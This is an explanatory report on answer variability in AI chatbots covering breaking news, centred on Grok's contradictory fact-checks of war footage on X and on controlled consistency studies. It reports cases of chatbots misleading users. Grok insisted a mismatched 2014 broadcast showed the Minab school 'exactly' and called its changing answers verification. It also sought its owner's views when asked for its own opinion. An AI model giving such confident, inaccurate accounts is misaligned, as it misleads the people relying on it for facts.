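# When Many People Ask a Chatbot About the Same Event: Answer Variability and Misinformation

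## What does it mean for answers to vary between users?

Answer variability is the tendency of an AI assistant to give different answers to people who ask it the same question. In June 2025, in the first days of a war between Israel and Iran, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the site, whether a video of a bombed airport was real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that replies posted within the same minute sometimes contradicted each other. One reply denied the destruction, while another said that strikes had damaged the airport.

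The video was an AI-made fake, so the replies that called it real were misinformation. It is harder to say whether the disagreement between replies was a further fault or only a sign that some of them were wrong. That depends largely on what caused the disagreement, and understanding the cause requires a rough idea of how an assistant produces an answer.

### How an assistant produces an answer

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are each built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

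OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". "Right", "around" and "back" are all plausible, so there is some randomness in what comes out, and OpenAI tells its users plainly that the same question may bring different answers. The usual way to pick is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. (A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw.)

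Suppose the verdict on a video depends on one token, and the model gives "yes, it is real" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.7. Of a thousand people who ask, about three hundred will be told yes. Two people who ask independently will get opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so once the model has written "yes", it will most likely go on to explain why the video is real. All thousand people get a fluent reply with reasons, and none of the replies includes the 0.3 probability. Real verdicts seldom depend on a single token, but the arithmetic is the same if 0.3 is the share of complete replies that say yes.

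A breaking event happens after the model's training has ended, so the assistant has to search the web or a platform and give the model what it finds, a step called retrieval. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. The best scored above 90%. When the researchers switched off web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Over 70% of all errors came from retrieving the wrong source or no useful source. When the models had the right page, they almost always extracted the right answer.

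ChatGPT may run different searches for two people who ask the same question. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries, and may send more after the first results come back. It can use the person's approximate location and saved memories to write these queries. This is helpful when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, since ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. But the same process can also give the model different pages when two people ask whether an airport was hit.

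Searches can differ even when nothing about the user does. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tested a working assistant that answers questions about product documentation, running each of 739 questions ten times with fixed settings. The system found the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For nearly a fifth of the questions, then, finding the right page was partly luck. When two answers to the same question differed in substance, the runs had most often first diverged in the search (43.9% of such pairs). In another 18.0%, the searches were identical and the runs diverged in writing the final text. Searches over news are probably no steadier, since news pages change by the minute while product manuals rarely change.

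Answers also depend on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's question and that users rarely see. Changing it can alter the answers for everybody at once. In July 2025, xAI found that its Grok 4 model, when asked for its opinion, searched for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk had said on the topic. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the company's fix, which was mainly a new line in the prompt calling for independent analysis. xAI publishes its prompts for the Grok assistant and for the bot on X. Answers can also vary by account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that can shape a reply, and their availability varies by plan and region.

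*@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checking requests on X, suggests that this wrapping may affect factual verdicts. In a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, clearly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through xAI's developer interface did not fall significantly short of the human rate. The versions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt or the search. Still, it suggests that testing a model through a developer interface can miss what users of the product receive.

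### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose a ferry runs aground one morning and people ask an assistant whether anyone has died. No deaths are confirmed until three in the afternoon, when the harbour authority announces two.

| Kind of difference | Example | Which answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | At 11:00 two people type the same question; one reads "no deaths", the other "three dead". | One of the two |
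| Paraphrase variation | At 11:00 "Did anyone die?" always brings "no deaths", while "Were there fatalities?" always brings "three dead". | All answers to one wording |
| Warranted change | At 11:00 the answer is "no deaths"; at 16:00 it is "two dead". | None |
| Steady error | All day everyone reads "three dead", the toll of a different accident last year. | All |

The table includes steady error because it is easily mistaken for reliability. An observer who compared the answers would find that they all agree. Warranted change can look like unreliability, because two screenshots, one reporting no deaths and the other two, seem to contradict each other until somebody checks the times. An assistant that still answered "no deaths" at 16:00 would be wrong, even though it was consistent with its earlier answers.

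Personal settings complicate this scheme slightly, because two people who type the same words may not be submitting the same input. But if location or saved memories change the answer to a question such as whether passengers died, the difference counts as run-to-run variation, because nothing about the user is relevant to that question. Such differences may be more common for news than for other topics. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to different demographic groups and found less agreement on fast-changing topics with many sources, such as housing costs, and on politically contested ones, such as border security.

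*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It examines rewording alone, with the randomness of sampling removed, and treats repeated sampling of one prompt as a separate, complementary test. The distinction matters in practice because a system that always picks the most probable token could give one person the same answer every time and still give a different one to a neighbour who phrased the question differently.

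*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary errors from consistent ones. It uses the word "confabulation" only for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, not for errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions.

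*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) shows how a single test conceals whether a model will repeat its error. Two versions of the Llama 3 model made the same mistake on a question about a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options, one version kept changing its answer, while the other chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. Asking again would have revealed that the first version was unreliable. It would have made the second version's wrong answer look more credible, and only an outside check would have caught the mistake.

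Answers vary in the sense meant here when their verdicts differ, not just their wording. "No deaths reported" and "officials have not announced any fatalities" are worded differently but give the same verdict. That kind of variation is harmless and very common. Gupta and colleagues scored every pair of answers to the same question on two scales that run roughly from 0 to 1. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.90, and overlap of wording averaged 0.49.

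The first figure can hide contradictions, because two sentences that differ only by a "not" can also score high on such a measure. Their second check, in which another language model judged whether two answers were equivalent, is a better guide. Ten runs make 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 in all, and the model judged 8,092 of these, about 24%, not equivalent. Many of those pairs probably differed only in detail or completeness. But in 185 pairs, about half a percent of the total, the answers directly contradicted each other on a factual claim even though the two runs had followed the same steps up to the final text. This count excludes any contradictions that began with a difference in the search.

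In an intermediate case, one person reads "yes" and another reads "this is unconfirmed". These replies do not contradict each other, but they leave the two people with different beliefs about what is known. That difference matters for a breaking event, so it should count as a difference of verdict.

### One false answer, or a set that disagrees

Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. This is close to how specialists use the word. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* asked 150 academics, who defined it as false and misleading information but disagreed about how much intent matters. Leaving intent out suits chatbots, because xAI's chatbot could give false information about an airport without anyone at the company intending to deceive.

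Under that definition, variability is a property of a set of answers, whereas a single answer can be false on its own. "Three dead" is false at 11:00 whether one person reads it or a million do. It is not obvious how a set of answers could be misinformation beyond the false answers it contains.

Suppose a thousand people ask two assistants the same ten yes-or-no questions. On each question, the first assistant gives a wrong answer to 300 people chosen at random. The second gives everyone the right answer to seven questions and the wrong answer to the other three. Both give 3,000 false answers out of 10,000, but only the first assistant's answers vary between users. If variability is itself a form of misinformation, the first assistant must have misinformed people in some way that the second did not, and counting false answers will not reveal it.

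Ganesh and colleagues would treat steady errors and inconsistent answers as different harms. In their view, steady errors spread misinformation, while inconsistent answers cause confusion, erode trust and let people cherry-pick the reply that suits them. But they also argue that a correct answer that changes with the prompt deserves as much caution as an incorrect one, because it was right partly by accident. By that reasoning, even a correct answer could be misleading. The 700 people who got a correct "no" from the first assistant learned something true. But if the reply presented an answer that depended partly on chance as an established finding, they may also have got a false idea of how strongly the assistant's evidence supported it.

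### How many people ask, and who sees the reply

Small rates of disagreement matter more when the audience is very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company. Far fewer people use assistants for news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, reports that 10% of respondents do so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The report rests on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette notes that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

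Of those who use chatbots for news, 35% ask for the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. In both cases, they mainly want the chatbot's answer, and many don't regularly check the source behind it. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about clicking through, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often went on to the original source, so fewer than half of these users say they do so regularly.

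Most of these exchanges are private. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the ferry sees only their own answer, so they can't tell whether it contradicts what a stranger was told. On X, however, users have been able to ask Grok questions by tagging it in a reply since March 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025), and its answers appear as public posts. Contradictory answers can appear close together under the same video, and partisans can screenshot whichever one helps their side.

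The public traffic is large. DFRLab cites a count of roughly 450,000 posts by Grok in English, Arabic and Spanish over four days in June 2025, and classed nearly 130,000 of them as related to the war. *@Grok Is This True?* collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity from between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

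Public replies therefore let outsiders see the answers a real crowd receives, and much of the field evidence concerns one product on one platform. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* found the same pattern during the 2026 war in Iran as with the airport video, with Grok's replies sometimes calling one AI-made video fake and sometimes treating it as real. The companies hold the records of private chats, and when Michigan Public published its report, they had released no data on how often people turned to chatbots for current events. Researchers without access to those records have to ask the questions themselves many times and infer from the spread of replies what a crowd of users would have read.

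## What happened when crowds asked about one event?

The best public record of a crowd questioning a chatbot about one event is the chatbot's replies about the airport video of June 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected and compared these replies, and examined several other viral posts from the first days of the war.

### The airport video

A video that appeared to show Ben Gurion Airport, near Tel Aviv, in ruins after Iran's retaliatory strikes reached more than 6.8 million views on X. The uploader insisted it was real and challenged other users to check with Grok. He then tagged the chatbot himself, and its reply contradicted him. Other users kept asking, tagging Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

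Some replies called the footage likely fabricated. Others treated it as genuine, and some of those attributed the damage to a real event, a Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May. Others placed the wrecked airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some replies reported that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only words in it are "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

DFRLab found that before a Community Note (a correction written and rated by users of X) appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The share rises to 34% if it includes replies that confirmed the damage but named another airport. At the 31% rate, two randomly chosen people who asked would have received opposite verdicts on the Tel Aviv claim about 43% of the time.

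Few people received a false confirmation directly. Of the 312 replies, 67 cited the note, so at most 245 came before it. At a rate of 31%, that makes at most about 76 false confirmations, compared with 6.8 million views, though anyone who read the thread could also see those replies.

The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok's replies began citing it at 2:40, and their accuracy improved. The people asking had no reason to change their wording at 2:40, but Grok could now retrieve a short text about this exact video. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore probably came from a lack of direct evidence, though this was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. Some disagreement remained, as some later replies still described the footage as real while the note was on display.

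Community Notes rarely provide this kind of help, and when they do, it is usually late. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) took a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to verify something, and matched the questioned posts with Community Notes. Of 29,294 questioned posts, 3.3% had a note on display when the researchers collected the data, and only 55 posts had one before the first sampled question to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. So most people who ask about a breaking event get their answer during the period when, in the airport case, about a third of the replies were wrong.

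DFRLab's other examples suggest why that period is difficult. A second AI-made video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Several of Grok's replies called it real and cited reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reporting was accurate, but it was about the war and could not establish that the video was genuine. When a fake depicts something that is really happening nearby, a search returns many accurate reports that seem to support it.

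Some replies contradicted each other even when the facts were settled. Users also asked whether an X account called Daily Iran Military belonged to the Iranian state. One reply called it the official account of Iran's military, and another said it was not. The account was labelled a commentary account, and its status did not depend on that morning's events.

### The general and the April Fool's joke

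Grok replied consistently to another viral claim from the same days. On 13 June, a user posted that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. More than four million people saw the post. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's fact-checks of the claim and found that they consistently said it could not be verified.

Everyone was told that the claim was unverified, which was a defensible but limited answer. The same user had published the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke, and mentioning this would have told people much more.

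The contrast with the airport video shows that a crowd asking about a breaking event does not always get contradictory answers. One possible reason is that the Qaani post came with no footage that a model could mistake for evidence, and a search would not have turned up reports of a similar real event. This is only a guess from two cases, and DFRLab's study was not designed to test it.

Grok seems to rarely decline to give a verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, it rated 40.0% of the posts it answered as true, 37.9% as false and 20.0% as mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. The actual refusal rate may be somewhat higher, because a language model classified the replies, and in a check of 100 it found one refusal while the two human coders found seven and six.

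### What the airport replies cannot separate

People asked about the airport in their own words and tagged Grok at different times and at different points in the conversation, so the spread of verdicts mixes several of the kinds of difference described earlier. Some of it may be run-to-run variation, some may be paraphrase variation, and some may come from the surrounding posts, if Grok took them into account. The shift after 2:40 was partly warranted change, because new evidence had been published.

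Very little new evidence about an airport can appear in under a minute, so the reversals within a single minute are unlikely to be warranted changes. Differences in wording or position in the thread could still explain them. Isolating run-to-run variation requires sending identical words many times while holding everything else fixed. The repeated questioning by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact comes closer to that.

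DFRLab's comparison describes the answers the crowd received. A user who asked a casual question under the video could not know that different phrasing, or a different place in the thread, might have led to the opposite answer.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and one of the first strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south. Footage from the school spread quickly, and users asked Grok where and when it had been filmed. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced Grok's answers and found three incompatible ones. BOOM's *AI Fails & Newsroom Narratives*, a newsletter by the same journalist, reports that Grok gave all three within 24 hours.

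ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) records similar conflicts over other images from the war. The review also appeared under the name of the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh.

| What users asked about | What it was | What Grok's replies called it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a bombed school | Minab, 28 February 2026 | Peshawar, 2014; Kabul, 2021; Minab, 2026 | Chandra |
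| Photographs of freshly dug graves | Minab, after the school strike | Jakarta; in other replies, a different explanation | ASL19 |
| Video of missiles falling like rain | AI-made | In English, Iranian strikes on Israel; in Arabic, footage linked to Gaza | ASL19 |
| Video of a crowd around a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei | AI-made | Fabricated in some replies, real in others | ASL19 |

The wrong answers about the school were confident and detailed. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video from Minab. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two matched exactly, down to a silver car.

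Users later accused Grok of lying, and it replied that it was "just updating on verification". That could justify only its last change, from a wrong answer to the right one. The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building in the video to coordinates in Minab, and news organisations verified other clips, so a correction after such work would be warranted. Grok's earlier change from Peshawar to Kabul replaced one false answer with another, and no verification had supported either.

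The two false locations probably came from posts on X. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, published later in 2026, reports that several posts had wrongly claimed the images from Minab came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, the same two countries named in Grok's wrong answers. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, describes a report by its Catalan counterpart, 3Cat, in which the Kabul answer also appeared to reflect misinformation on X. If so, Grok may have given users different answers because its searches found different rumours.

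The same process could also spread accurate information. Factnameh began checking the Minab images within hours of the strike, and Grok's replies soon cited its findings. ASL19 counted three replies that mentioned Factnameh on 27 February, 147 the next day and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. The school was the main subject of these replies, but not the only one. So while some users read that the footage came from Peshawar or Kabul, others probably got an answer based on a professional check of the same images.

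This evidence doesn't give an error rate, because Chandra and ASL19's first report collected failures, and ASL19's later count includes only replies that named one particular fact-checker. The DFRLab study is more informative about error rates because it examined the replies to a single video and measured what share were wrong.

The video of falling missiles was AI-made, and Grok's English and Arabic answers about it were both false. An English speaker and an Arabic speaker who compared replies would have learned that at least one was wrong, but they could not have found the truth by choosing between them. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok's guess about what an image shows depends partly on the words of the question, so asking in another language can change the answer.

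A second chatbot is not always a reliable check. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, both Gemini and Grok misidentified an authentic photograph of the Minab graves, placing it in Turkey or Indonesia. Someone who consulted both might have found that they disagreed about the country, or that they agreed the picture was unrelated to Iran.

### A photograph from the White House

In September 2026, a journalist got the same wrong answer from Grok each time he asked about an altered photograph of Elon Musk. Musk had attended a state dinner that Donald Trump hosted for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on September 24. By the next morning, X users were sharing a photograph in which Musk seemed to be balancing silverware on his finger. Novak (2026) reported in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, that somebody had altered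 a picture by the Getty photographer Kevin Dietsch. The original was widely available online.

Novak asked Grok whether the image was AI-made. Grok replied that the photo was real and gave the date, the room and the hosts. Novak then asked what Musk was doing and why Musk was holding his silverware like that. Both times, Grok described a man in the middle of a gesture and raised no doubts about the image. When Novak asked a last time whether the picture was real, Grok's reply began, "Yes, I'm sure it's real".

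These answers cannot establish that the model was consistently wrong about the picture, because they all came from one conversation. When Novak asked again, the model's input included its earlier statements that the picture was authentic, which made another confirmation more likely. The repeated confirmations are therefore closer to one answer than to several independent ones. People who asked in new conversations may have received different answers. Because earlier answers influence later ones, a user who doubts an answer learns little by asking "are you sure?" in the same chat.

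Novak also tried three other assistants. ChatGPT and Gemini both identified the picture as fake, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused together. Microsoft's Copilot found too little evidence to decide. Four people each using a different product could therefore have received one "real", two "fake" and one "unconfirmed", even if each product gave everyone the same answer. The viral picture had no Community Note when Novak published the story.

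### The scale of the questioning

These episodes attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often crowds receive conflicting answers. Larger collections of requests are a better guide, although they were not compiled to measure conflict.

The largest study is *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. The February 2026 version covers about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity. Wack and Warren cite the September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, which covers 1,555,275.

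The revision also nearly closes the 9.5-percentage-point gap between the Grok bot's agreement with human fact-checkers and the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. In the September figures, which Wack and Warren report for 188 posts, Grok-3's agreement with the fact-checkers is 57.9% and the fact-checkers' agreement with one another is 59.3%. This weakens the earlier suggestion that the bot on X does worse than the underlying model, though it also shows that trained people often disagree about such posts.

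The February version also compares Grok with Perplexity. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third or so, their ratings differed less sharply. These figures don't show how often either bot contradicts itself.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When the bots disagreed, the conflicting verdicts would therefore have gone to groups with different political leanings. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers revealed which bot had written the fact-checks, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

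Wack and Warren's data bear more directly on whether Grok contradicts itself. In their sample, Grok gave at least one verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts, and 233 of these (1.2%) received conflicting verdicts. That percentage is far too low as an estimate of how often Grok contradicts itself, because the sample includes only one request in ten and at least three-quarters of the posts have a single verdict. The sample contains 23,572 verdicts, so at most 4,530 posts can have more than one. Among posts with more than one verdict, at least 5% received conflicting ones.

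Even this minimum is uncertain. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to classify Grok's replies, and Claude and a human coder gave opposite labels to 3–5% of the replies that both read as a clear true or false. A single misreading can make two matching replies look contradictory. The data are consistent with a moderate amount of real conflict, but classification errors might account for much of the apparent conflict.

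The sample also shows that the best-known cases are unusual. About 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 89.8% were about whether a stated claim was true. The airport, school, missile and dinner cases were all about images or video. The Qaani replies suggest but do not establish that Grok's verdicts vary more on footage than on written claims. If they do, these cases overstate how much its answers conflict in ordinary use.

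Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X. According to Wack and Warren's summary of the study, users mostly call on the bot to respond to a specific post, and its answers often reach only small audiences. This suggests that most contradictions between replies go unnoticed, because few people read one of the replies and fewer read both. A screenshot or a post that draws hundreds of questions can change that.

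Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, has built a public dashboard called the Grok-is-this-True Tracker to find such posts. It lists the posts that prompted the most English-language fact-check requests to Grok, with the number of requests, Grok's median reply and any attached or proposed Community Notes. Indicator strongly advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or conflict imagery. It treats a burst of questions as a sign that a post may contain misinformation or an important claim, whatever Grok replies.

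The median suits that purpose, but it does not show how much the replies disagree. Before the note appeared, about two-thirds of the replies to the airport video did not confirm the damage, so their median would have been a rejection or something close to it. The median could be the same for a post where every reply rejected the claim. The full spread of replies is needed to tell the two cases apart.

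## How often do assistants contradict themselves on current affairs?

Controlled tests come closer than the airport replies to showing how often an assistant contradicts itself, but each test can detect only some kinds of difference. In some of the tests with the newest questions, each question was asked only once.

### Two runs, one after the other

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measures how much chatbots' judgments on US politics vary from run to run. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations (Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet, and Claude Opus at two effort settings) to judge 40 actions of the last four presidential administrations and 15 hypothetical reforms. The chatbots rated each action's long-term effect on the US population with a whole number from −5 to +5, where negative numbers meant a bad effect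 and positive numbers a good one.

Vasilyev ran the prompts through the ordinary chat interfaces twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The second run immediately followed the first, in a fresh chat with an identical prompt, so differences between them are almost purely run-to-run variation. The two runs gave an action opposite signs in under 1% of pairs for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Each configuration produced 1,200 such pairs, so the sign changed between runs nearly 48 times in the month for Gemini and fewer than 12 times for each Claude configuration. Two different configurations asked on the same day gave opposite signs in 4.3% of pairs, only slightly more often than two runs of Gemini did.

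These rates count only outright reversals. If one run scored an action +2 and the other scored it 0, the pair does not count, although the two readers would come away with different views. Vasilyev also repeated any run in which a chatbot refused to give scores, so the data contain no cases where one run gave a verdict and the other refused.

Responses were also much more divided on a few items than the averages suggest. Across all the chatbots and days, 54% of responses scored the expansion of parole and asylum admissions as positive, 29% as negative and 17% as zero. Two of these responses drawn at random would have opposite signs about 31% of the time. Most of the other actions received similar scores across responses. On average, 94% of the scores for an action were within one point of its median.

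Breaking news should produce more reversals than this. The latest of the 40 actions dates from January 2026, more than half a year before the experiment began, and Vasilyev stopped there partly to keep most of the actions within the models' training data. A model can judge them largely from what it learned in training, so its answer depends much less on which pages a search finds. The evidence is also stable, since one more day of news can hardly change how a model judges something a president did years ago. When a ferry has just run aground, a model has to rely much more on search, and the evidence is still changing.

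The presidential task is harder in one respect, because nobody can look up a policy's net effect over fifty years, while a death toll has a right answer. On balance, though, Vasilyev's rates are more plausibly a minimum for the rates on breaking events than an estimate of them.

An older audit suggests the rate can be much higher. Vasilyev, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) used the standard interfaces to give three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. When they submitted the same prompt in new chats, the accuracy of the responses differed for up to 53% of the prompts. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from Vasilyev's newer study, because an answer can become less accurate without reversing its verdict, 53% is the top of the range, and the chatbots were at least two years older. But the audit covered an ongoing war surrounded by false claims,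 which is much closer to the airport video than a list of past presidential decisions is.

### The same question for ten weeks

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), Full Fact describes ten weeks of asking leading AI models the same questions every day. For this first report, its fact checkers and data scientists annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support.

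Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer to the same question over time" and when the question is asked in different ways. This definition covers both run-to-run variation and paraphrase variation. A justified change in an answer would also count as inconsistency unless the annotators allowed for it. Full Fact therefore needs its separate timeliness criterion, which covers whether an answer is current.

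The models answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. (In an earlier trial on false claims circulating online, Full Fact (2026) had found misinformation in several models' answers, both before and after it published its own articles.) The recurring weaknesses were mostly errors that the chatbots made consistently, such as presenting outdated information as current or giving the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", and in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer.

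The title describes a wrong answer on one day and a right one on the next. If the facts did not change overnight, there are at least three possible explanations. The assistant may have given a wrong answer by chance on Sunday, its search may have found a better page on Monday, or the company may have changed the product in between. Asking once a day is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Under any of them, a person who asked on Sunday would have had no reason to ask again on Monday.

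Changes to the product may be fairly common. Vasilyev identified three in a single month, and the interface made none of them clear to users. In the first, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked each day when its training data ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it scored actions zero about twice as often. Vasilyev infers that the company was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. On 28 September Sonnet gave both dates at different times of day, so two people who used it that day may have been using different systems.

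In the middle of the month, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The visible signs were that one option had a new name and another was gone. The chatbot's confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale, its scores became milder, and it became more consistent between runs. The third change affected Claude Opus 5 on five days in the week before its successor came out. The share of actions scored zero rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. The cause is unknown.

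None of these changes was warranted, because the history of the Obama administration did not change in September 2026. A user comparing two screenshots could not tell the changes from run-to-run variation.

Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the order of the items, which changed every day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral.

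### Questions about the same day's news

Suzgun and colleagues did test fresh news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's top stories from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn these into 150 five-option questions a day, each about a specific detail such as a figure, name or place. All six assistants answered the questions in parallel, with web search switched on.

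The researchers then tested four of the assistants on questions that contained a subtle mistake. For example, a BBC article described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question applied that description to the six survivors. An assistant succeeded if it rejected the false premise or gave the true facts despite it.

| Assistant | Right on ordinary questions | Right when the premise was false | Noticed the false premise |
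|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The first column covers all six languages, while the false-premise tests used only English questions from four days. The four assistants scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from those days, so harder news does not explain their lower scores on the false-premise questions. Grok 4 often answered correctly without detecting the false premise, while Claude often detected it but still failed to give the right answer.

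When many people ask about a breaking event, some may misremember it and include a false premise in their question. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Somebody who asks why three people died on the ferry and somebody who asks whether anyone died are asking different questions, so a difference between their answers is not strictly paraphrase variation, but it still leaves them with different beliefs about the ferry.

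The ordinary scores also overstate how accurate the assistants are for real users, who do not supply five answer options. On a single day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell the most, by 22 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell the least, by 11.

Accuracy also varied by language, from between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services to 79.3% for Hindi, where every assistant did worst. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, even the five strongest systems were wrong about 16% of the time in Hindi, compared with 5–8% elsewhere.

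Each assistant answered each question once, so these data give only an upper limit on how often its answers would change between runs. When a question has one right option, two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 4.4% of the time, so two runs would differ on at most 8.8% of questions. For GPT-5 the limit is 30%. The actual rates could be much lower, and would be zero if each assistant repeated the same errors in every run. On open questions, where accuracy was about 71%, the limit rises to 58%, which is too high to be very informative.

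The same reasoning gives a minimum for disagreement between products. Gemini 3 Flash was right 10.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, so the two must have answered at least about 11% of the questions differently, and at most about 19%. Even the minimum is well above the 4.3% rate of opposite signs that Vasilyev found between configurations, although the two tests define disagreement differently.

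The daily scores don't measure how consistent an assistant's answers are. GPT-5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points from day to day, but with 150 new questions every day, chance alone would produce almost exactly that much variation, even in an assistant that never changed an answer.

### What journalists found

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, rate more than 3,000 whole answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published on 21 October 2025, reports that almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated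 information.

These figures are much worse than the scores above 90% recorded a few months later, but the two tests set different standards. An assistant can choose the right option out of five and still fail a journalist's check of its sources. Newer products and better search may also explain some of the gap. The EBU study found that problems recurred across countries and languages, but it didn't measure how often an assistant would have given the same journalist a different answer if asked again.

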